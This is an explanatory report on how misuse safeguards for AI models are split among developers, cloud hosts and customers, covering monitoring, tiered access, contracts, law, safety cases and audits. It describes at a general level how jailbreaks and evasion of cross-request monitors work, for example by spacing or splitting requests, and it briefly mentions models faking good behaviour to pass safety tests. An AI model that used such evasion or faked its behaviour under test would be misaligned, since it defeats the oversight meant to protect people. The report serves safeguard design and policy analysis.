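Help Net Security reports that on Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry is due later. On every platform, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's staff can read the conversations.

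"Zero data retention" is therefore an easily misunderstood name for what EFS provides. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) explains that the records still exist in the customer's storage. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, confirms that Anthropic still requires 30 days of storage for its Fable and Mythos models. An insurer would be wrong to promise its clients that nobody keeps their data.

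How far back the monitor looks is less clear. In September, Anthropic referred only to a "rolling window" of traffic, and Help Net Security noted that the length matters because an attacker can hide by spacing requests out. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, has since told Metz that the software will do occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. He may have meant that each scan takes 15 minutes, in which case it could still cover the whole month, or that each scan covers only 15 minutes of traffic and would miss an attacker who sent one request a day. The first reading seems more likely, because the 30-day storage rule would make little sense under the second.

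EFS also leaves out much of what a company might do with Claude. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, says it excludes uploaded files, the results of batch jobs, the containers in which Claude runs code, and sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. EFS also excludes workspaces set up for US health-privacy rules. Leaving out hosted agents is awkward, because catching attacks by agents is one of Anthropic's main reasons for monitoring across requests. A company that says EFS monitors "our use of Claude" should check which of its uses go through the covered interface.

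### The work that moves to the customer

The customer takes over jobs that Anthropic or the cloud company would otherwise do. It manages the storage and the keys and pays its cloud company for them, a cost Turow expects to be immaterial. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS itself. Staff are probably the larger expense. According to Abdullahi, a customer on Anthropic's own platform has seven calendar days to respond to a flagged case.

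Suppose the insurer's employees have 10,000 conversations a day and the monitor opens a case for one in 5,000. That would produce two cases a day, most of them false alarms if real misuse is rare. An insurer with a security team can handle that, but a ten-person start-up might have trouble. The start-up also had less influence on the design, because the more than 100 customers Anthropic consulted were, according to Help Net Security, a self-selected group of large buyers.

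The customer's staff are supposed to review flagged transcripts, so they also need a way to read them. Exame reports that EFS stores its records in a protected format that the staff can't read directly, even though the customer holds the keys. The flagged case contains ID numbers instead of text. Presumably the staff use these to look up the conversations in the company's own logs, at the gateway or in the chatbot's software. If so, a company that has never turned on logging would receive a flagged case with no conversation to review. Any company joining the beta should use a harmless planted case to test whether its staff can find the conversation before it relies on the system.

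Moving the review to these companies has advantages. Many of them work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and their staff already have clearance. Their staff also know more about the context. If an insurer reviews a flagged case involving forty attempts to open client records, someone there can find out in an hour that the employee was preparing for an audit, which Anthropic might never learn.

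### What Anthropic can no longer check

The customer might dismiss a case because a careful investigation found that the alarm was false, because the security team was busy, or because a manager was protecting a colleague. Anthropic would receive the same answer each time. It can see metadata about the alerts, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows it to limit or suspend a customer it suspects of breaking the rules. Anthropic would presumably notice a long run of dismissed alerts about biological weapons, but it can't read the conversations to check whether the dismissals were right.

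This matters most when the customer itself sanctions the misuse. In the chikungunya case described earlier, the developers of a platform for virologists used zero data retention to hide what their users were asking. Under EFS, an organisation like that would receive the alerts about itself. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, and a large bank is unlikely to be a front for a weapons programme, so Anthropic now relies on careful vetting to guard against some of the misuse that reviewers used to look for.

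Anthropic may also find it harder to connect activity across customers. A monitor that scans the insurer's storage can compare the insurer's own accounts, but records of the rest of an attack may be in another company's storage. The French-speaking activist who rotated stolen keys from several owners would have left only a few requests with each owner. Anthropic could still compare the alerts if each company's share of the requests was suspicious enough to trigger one.

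The customer also has control through its keys. If it withdrew them, the monitoring software could presumably no longer read the records. Anthropic would probably notice that the scans had stopped, but it couldn't learn what they would have found.

EFS adds monitoring across requests, which ordinary zero data retention lacks, but it removes the review by Anthropic's own staff that the June 2026 rule allows. Under that rule, Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers open flagged conversations and records every access in a log they can't alter. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a way for customers to see when Anthropic's staff have viewed their content, though it doesn't record automated processing. EFS gives Anthropic no obvious way to check that somebody on the customer's side has read a flagged conversation, so Anthropic has to take the customer's word for it.

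Other arrangements leave different blind spots. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. That exposes far less of a customer's data, but if somebody splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces, no classifier flags them and AWS has none of them to compare. OpenAI is also testing private inference, which Metz describes as hiding prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its technology processes them. Any filter would then have to work without OpenAI's staff seeing the text it checks.

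### Access for vetted users

A provider can also divide the work by applying different safeguards to different users, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic limits Mythos to organisations it trusts with answers that Fable's filters would withhold.

The later versions keep this arrangement, and Anthropic has worked with the US government to set up an access programme for Mythos 5.1's biology abilities. OpenAI's arrangement is similar. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

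Tiers help with requests like the penetration tester's, because the provider vets the person or institution once instead of inferring intent from each prompt. In exchange, the vetted organisation has to do what the filter would have done: decide which employees may use the model, confirm that the system owner has permitted each job, remove people who leave, and protect the accounts. Passing the provider's check shows only that the organisation was suitable when it applied.

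Higher-tier accounts have fewer filters, which makes them more valuable to thieves and gives the provider more reason to monitor vetted users than ordinary ones. EFS limits that monitoring, since it covers Mythos as well as Fable. A vetted organisation that adopted it would have the weakest filters and would also be the only party able to read its flagged conversations. That may be acceptable for a security company with strong internal controls. But the claim that "Anthropic monitors all use of Mythos" would be misleading, because Anthropic's software would monitor such a customer's use while its staff would see only the alert.

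### Models that nobody else is watching

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the trained network, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Once the insurer does this, the developer doesn't see the insurer's requests and has no filter on them, no stored conversations and no account to suspend. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch.

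The developer's refusal training comes with the downloaded model, but whoever runs the model can remove much of it with further training. Everything else is up to the deployer. An honest deployer can build quite good protection. For example, an insurer that runs the model on its own machines can use a linear probe on the model's activations, which a customer of a hosted model cannot do. It can also add an open filter such as Llama Guard, after testing it on its own traffic. But it has to notice new jailbreaks and retrain its filters without help from a company that sees attacks on thousands of other customers.

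None of these safeguards constrains a deployer who wants to misuse the model, which is the strongest argument against releasing the weights of a very dangerous one. The benefit of releasing weights is that the insurer's client data never leaves its building. EFS achieves this only partly and requires a far more complex system.

Some companies rent an open-weight model from a cloud service instead of running it themselves. The host can filter and monitor its use, but may do less than it does for a closed model. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, from its rule of keeping flagged traffic, although its general abuse detection may still apply to them. A deployer should therefore ask what the host does for the specific model.

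### What the contracts require

Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, binds everyone who sends text to Claude. This includes businesses that use its API, customers who use it through cloud companies, and end users of products built on it, who may not know which model they are using. Anthropic can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off anyone who breaks the policy.

In practice, Anthropic's relationship is with the deployer. In *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk warns that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may be exposed to its own users' behaviour, and advises such companies to check that their terms of use cover the conduct Anthropic prohibits. AWS explicitly makes the customer responsible for whatever its end users put into Bedrock or generate with it.

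According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the new policy also requires deployers to provide qualified human oversight when Claude is used for decisions about people's health, finances, legal rights or livelihoods, and to tell the people affected that AI is involved. Operators of potentially dangerous machines must be able to monitor and stop them. These duties mostly guard against bad decisions and accidents, and would not have helped the insurer catch the person who stole its client list.

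Cloud companies have long published shared-responsibility models, which list what the host secures and what the customer must secure. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* uses the standard version, in which AWS handles security "of" the cloud (its infrastructure) and the customer shares responsibility for security "in" the cloud. Microsoft's version for AI separates the platform, the application and how people use it, and makes the customer responsible for much of that use.

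These models were designed for problems that clearly belong to one side, such as an unpatched server, but misuse often doesn't fit that division. An employee can ask the insurer's chatbot about a virus while AWS's infrastructure is secure, the insurer's login works and the model is running normally. Holding the customer responsible for the request afterwards leaves open who should have been monitoring for it.

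### What the law requires

The EU AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently. Under the Act, a provider can be a company that develops a general-purpose model or one that builds a system on such a model and offers it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. An insurer that builds its own chatbot could be both a system provider and a deployer.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and give the companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the developer must also test it adversarially, reduce the risks it could cause across the EU, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has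 been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

An ordinary deployer has much lighter duties under the Act. The detailed ones apply to high-risk uses, which include hiring and pricing life insurance. Deployers of those systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so keeping them for only the 30 days that EFS requires would not be enough. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

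A chatbot that drafts letters and looks up clients probably isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require the insurer to monitor it for misuse, even after 2027. Other laws impose some duties. Under the EU's data protection law, the insurer must generally report the theft of the client list within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the theft is unlikely to put anybody's rights at risk. No similar deadline applies to the question about the virus.

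Open-weight models create another gap. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests treating a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it would normally not take on a model developer's duties. The original developer has those duties but can't see what happened.

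In the United States, the most relevant federal guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. In it, NIST advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, make sure safeguards are adequate before release, protect the model from theft, and collect and respond to evidence of misuse after release. The draft is mainly for developers but includes practices for others in the supply chain. A deployer can use it to decide what to ask its provider.

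The duty to warn the other side is the least clearly assigned. If the insurer discovers that an employee has been asking about viruses, the AI Act doesn't require it to inform Anthropic, which might have seen similar questions from elsewhere. If Anthropic notices a stolen key, the Act sets no deadline for warning the insurer. EFS sets a seven-day deadline in one direction, but a thief can steal a client database in an afternoon. A contract can do better by naming who filters each kind of misuse, who reads the alerts at weekends, and how many hours each side has to pass on a warning. But if somebody splits a project between two providers' models, usually no contract obliges either provider to warn the other.

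## From test results to a certificate of safety

A jailbreak test shows how one version of a filter handled one set of attacks. The system's safety also depends on the model behind the filter, the product around it, the people who attack it and the harm they could do. All of these can change after the test.

Suppose a filter lets through 1% of requests for malware. Those misses may hardly matter if the filter protects an old chatbot that writes poor code, but with a model as capable as Mythos 5, each one could give somebody a working attack. The test result also becomes less useful if the deployer connects the chatbot to a tool that can run code, somebody posts a new jailbreak online, or criminals switch to a kind of fraud the testers never tried. FAR.AI likewise doesn't treat a pass on its Minimal Standard as proof of safety.

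Concluding that a system is safe enough requires an argument that connects the test results to the harm the system could cause in use. Engineers in several industries present this argument and its evidence in a safety case, which applies only to a stated setting.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help somebody cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less expected harm than some threshold T, such as a number of deaths per year.

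The developer starts with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the assistant and how. The attacker here is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Experts must also judge that misuse by such novices is the only way the assistant could push the risk above T, so the argument fails if the assistant could give a skilled team equally dangerous help. The $30,000 limit is fairly large, about twice FAR.AI's $14,200 lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak in Fable 5.

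For the next step, red-teaming, specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of the project, and the developer pays skilled testers to get the AI to answer them. For each tester, the developer plots the time spent evading safeguards against the number of requests answered, with partial credit for partly useful answers. Closing the testers' accounts would interrupt the experiment, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

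The developer then uses an uplift model to turn this time into expected harm. In each situation, the yearly risk is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant, for the assistant without safeguards, and for the assistant with them. Experts estimate p(t) for the first two, with help from tests of what the model can do. The red-team results supply the third:

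p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many the attacker would make per week on an unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for all r requests. In other words, safeguards make an attacker take longer to reach a given stage of the project, but don't change the chance of success at that stage.

For example, suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000. Half of them would keep going for ten weeks, which gives a 2% chance of success with an unguarded assistant and 0.1% with no assistant. Safeguards add thirty weeks, and only 5% of the attackers would keep going for forty. To keep the sums simple, nobody succeeds earlier and extra time doesn't help. With these invented numbers, the expected deaths per year are:

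- no assistant: 20 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 10
- unguarded assistant: 20 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 200
- guarded assistant: 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

The guarded assistant adds 10 deaths a year to the 10 that would happen anyway. If T is 15, the developer may release it.

After release, the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets, and the developer keeps updating its risk estimate. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily, but they checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly removes all protection. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed T, because a novice's project is slow. They leave faster threats as an open problem.

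### The weakest inference

The least reliable step is estimating expected harm from evasion time. A developer can measure how long its safeguards delay a skilled tester, but it has to ask experts how many people want to kill a thousand others and how long they would keep trying, because there have been too few such attempts to learn from.

The outcome can depend on how many attackers would persist. If 10% of the attackers in the example would persist for forty weeks, instead of 5%, the guarded assistant leads to 40 deaths a year. The harm it adds rises from 10 deaths a year to 30, twice the threshold, even though the filter and the red-team results are the same.

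The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests whether or not the assistant has safeguards, and never give up on using it. In the example, 45% of attackers would last ten weeks but not forty. If they worked without the assistant from the start, they would cause another 20 × 0.45 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 9 deaths. The guarded total would then be 29, the assistant would add 19 deaths instead of 10, and it would fail. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative. This assumption is easy to correct, but it's much harder to find a conservative figure for persistence that isn't so pessimistic that no system could pass.

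Other parts of the argument are weak too. Several claims rest only on "expert assessment", and the evidence that the developer will respond within a month is its own policy. Another claim is that language models don't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, a 2025 judgement that would need repeating for every new model. A developer can address these weaknesses by rehearsing its response, hiring better testers and running new experiments, but no experiment can show how long a would-be mass murderer would persist.

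Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right for decisions inside a company. A developer that releases a model because red-teamers needed 30 hours to break it has made similar guesses about attackers without writing them down. The uplift model can also show which guess matters most, but it would be a poor basis for telling the public that misuse will cause fewer than 15 deaths a year.

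### What older industries do differently

Safety cases formally entered British nuclear regulation in 1965, and engineers now use them for aircraft, cars and hospitals too. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers cite this history but leave out much of the method. They mainly criticize earlier papers, including a 2024 framework by Clymer and others that the misuse example builds on, but much of the criticism also applies to the example.

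Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. In most of them, developers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing too dangerous. In aerospace, they say, a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps. The developer in the misuse example starts with a model that can already help with a weapon and asks whether filters can contain it. A safety engineer would have asked much earlier whether the model needed that knowledge and whether the developer could leave it out of the training data.

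Feakins and colleagues propose that developers first list the hazards, or possible sources of harm. Developers would eliminate each hazard where they can and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe. They would record what they did about each one in a hazard log, from early development until the system's retirement. A named risk owner would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. British safety law usually requires this risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it further would take effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

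They also want developers to present the argument in an established notation, such as Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that shows the reasoning linking each claim to its evidence. They criticise one AI safety case for placing evidence directly under a claim without explaining why it is sufficient. The misuse example does the same when it cites only "expert assessment", so a reader can't tell who the experts were, what they looked at or whether any of them disagreed.

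Anthropic released Fable 5 expecting that people would find narrow jailbreaks. A hazard log could have recorded who accepted that risk, on what evidence, and what finding would make them reconsider. Officials might still have objected to Amazon's bypass, but they could have compared it with a limit Anthropic had set in advance.

The criticism is less convincing about what happens after release, since continuous red-teaming is central to the misuse example. Better records also wouldn't fix the example's weakest inference, because nobody can tell from a complete hazard log how long attackers will persist. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already planned to do. A longer process can produce paper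 safety too, unless somebody outside the company can challenge it.

### What outside bodies confirm

OpenAI's internal process has some of the same elements. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes Safeguards Reports, which explain how the company designs its protections and checks that they work. An internal advisory group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether to release the model. None of the main public arrangements requires an outside body to certify a misuse filter.

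| Arrangement | Who it applies to | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU | Nothing; the regulator can investigate and punish |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million | A process |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that apply for state designation | Nothing about an AI system; the state vets the auditor |
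| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Nothing about an AI system; the state registers the auditor |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Nothing; the companies promise outside audits of their controls |

The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, order the developer to reduce a risk, and remove the model from the market. But it doesn't have to approve a general-purpose model before release, so a model on sale in Europe may never have had an official inspection. A developer's own documents are not a substitute for one. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its published safety summary under the EU's voluntary code of practice and the framework that California law requires, but it is OpenAI's description of its own practices.

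Illinois comes closest to an independent check. In July 2026, it became the first US state to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). These penalties are small for a company with tens of billions in revenue, though it could lose customers over a bad audit.

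Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, the auditor sees unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, where it has not complied, and how well its internal controls work. The lead auditor must sign the report, "certifying the results of the audit", and the developer publishes a redacted version. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a certified audit, and many customers would think the model itself had been certified.

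The auditor doesn't have to attempt any jailbreaks. The law requires the developer to write and follow a safety framework, but the developer chooses the framework's thresholds. A developer that follows weak rules could therefore get a better report than one that occasionally breaks strict rules.

The law is also limited to catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. In the Senate's version, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. That definition would probably exclude a criminal who directs Claude through an online bank robbery, along with much of what Fable 5's cyber filters are meant to stop.

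The final law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, is stricter than the industry's own scales about information that is already available. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model" (the kind of general-purpose model behind chatbots). A developer therefore can't dismiss dangerous information from its model just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Anthropic's severity scale, by contrast, counts other AI models among the tools an attacker already has.

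California took a different approach in two laws signed on 9 September 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as the country's first framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, doesn't require any company to be assessed. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency will consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are independent of the companies they assess. It will also need procedures for suspending organisations for reasons such as conflicts of interest or false statements.

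The agency must publish a statement that its criteria don't endorse any AI system. When a California-designated organisation verifies a vendor's filter, the state has vetted the organisation but expressed no opinion of the filter. An audit that follows the state's standards can help the vendor in a lawsuit over harm, but it doesn't settle the case. AB 1405, the other law, creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

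The White House accord is the least demanding. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could therefore break its promise without breaking the law. Any audits will presumably examine how the companies manage risk, which is also a process.

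To certify a safeguard, outsiders would have to test the filters customers actually use, with access to confidential details, and test them again after important changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance that lead in this direction, from audits limited to a set period to continuous verification that holds up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. An annual compliance check is much closer to the bottom of that range.

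### Rules too vague to audit

An auditor can check a rule such as "add safeguards if more than 20% of test tasks succeed", but not one such as "add safeguards if the risk becomes significant". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that developers mostly write the second kind. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Only five of the nine had published a safety framework, and the thresholds in those frameworks were "rarely quantitative". (The summary puts this more mildly, saying that they "sometimes" lack quantitative thresholds.)

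The index also found that almost no company had an independent review of its safety evaluations. Reviewers noted that Anthropic had "no independent audit", although its framework had promised third-party audits, and that Google DeepMind had "no formal audit". Some outsiders tested the models, but in several cases the developer paid them or didn't disclose whether they were free to publish.

Illinois and California both let a developer pay its auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. That condition removes the most obvious incentive to write a favorable report, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again next year. An audit under these laws could therefore fall short of the independence some reviewers wanted.

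Two other findings affect the misuse safety case. First, none of the companies had run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, on the flagship models in the index. Without these trials, a developer has to rely more on expert opinion for the success curves in the uplift model. Second, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. A promise to restrict a model within a month is a different commitment, but a company can rewrite that policy too.

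The index relies mostly on public documents and company surveys that the institute couldn't verify, and it could have missed confidential audits. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before Fable 5's release, the Illinois law and the White House accord. The grades also depend on how much weight each reviewer gave to each issue. The finding about thresholds is more reliable, because anyone can check the published frameworks for numbers.

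### When a company claims too much

A company that overstates its safeguards can also break consumer law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices and has applied it to two detection products with problems much like those of misuse filters.

Evolv sells AI-powered scanners that look for weapons at the entrances of schools, stadiums and other buildings. In November 2024, the FTC accused it of falsely claiming that the scanners would detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. According to the FTC, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. When school officials made the scanners more sensitive, the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv had promised both few misses and few false alarms, but the school had to choose between them.

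Evolv settled the case, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims about what its scanners could detect and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts.

Workado advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of only 53% on general text, close to what a coin toss would achieve. According to the FTC, the underlying model worked well only on academic writing, but Workado sold the program for blog posts and other ordinary material. The order that ended the case bars Workado from making claims about accuracy without reliable evidence.

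The two FTC settlements suggest that a real test result isn't enough to support a marketing claim if customers will use the product on something the test didn't cover. Advertising Llama Guard's 97% to a company worried about hidden instructions would carry a similar risk. But neither case concerned jailbreaks, and two settlements don't establish how the FTC would treat a claim such as "no universal jailbreak".

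Illinois has added a narrower rule for AI developers. In the senate's version of the law, they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer can show this reasonableness much more easily if it keeps the test report behind each claim.

### The parts of a bounded claim

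A claim is bounded when a reader can tell where it stops applying. For a misuse filter, that takes seven pieces of information.

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| Harm covered | The specific kind of misuse, such as requests for working malware |
| Version and date | The filter, the model behind it, the product and the time of the test |
| Attacker and effort | The attackers' skill, time and money, and whether they adapted to the filter |
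| Test and tester | What the test measured, who chose the attacks, who ran it and who paid |
| Error rates | Harmful requests missed and harmless ones blocked, with the number of each tested |
| Responsible party | Who updates the filter, reads the alerts and responds to a new jailbreak |
| Voiding event | What would make the result out of date |

Developers are most likely to leave out the last part, because it commits them to withdrawing a claim they have already advertised. It also does the most to keep readers from mistaking an old result for a current one. For example, the August retraining of Fable 5's biology filter would have voided any earlier figures for it.

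Imagine that a vendor offers a gateway filter to the insurance company with the 3,000 employees, and its brochure reads: "Our AI firewall is certified safe and stops 99% of misuse." With invented test results, a bounded version might read:

"In a test from 2 to 6 November 2026, version 4.2 of our filter blocked 396 of 400 requests for working malware sent to the insurer's chatbot, which ran on Claude Fable 5.1. The requests used published jailbreaks that the testers did not adapt to the filter. An outside laboratory chose the requests and ran the test for a fixed fee. Of 10,000 ordinary requests from employees that week, the filter blocked 12, all harmless. We update the filter and respond to new jailbreaks, and the insurer reviews flagged requests. This result no longer applies if the filter, the model or the chatbot's tools change, or if anyone reports a jailbreak that gets past the filter."

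The 99% is still there, but the insurer can now see that it covers only malware, not an employee stealing the client list, and that the test used only 400 requests. If the laboratory drew those requests at random from a larger collection, the filter's true detection rate on that collection could plausibly be anywhere from about 97.5% to 99.7%. The word "certified" is gone because the laboratory measured the filter's performance but didn't check it against a standard.

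Most brochures don't have room for a paragraph this long, so the vendor could print "blocked 99% of 400 published malware jailbreaks in an independent test, November 2026" and put the full statement where a buyer can easily find it.
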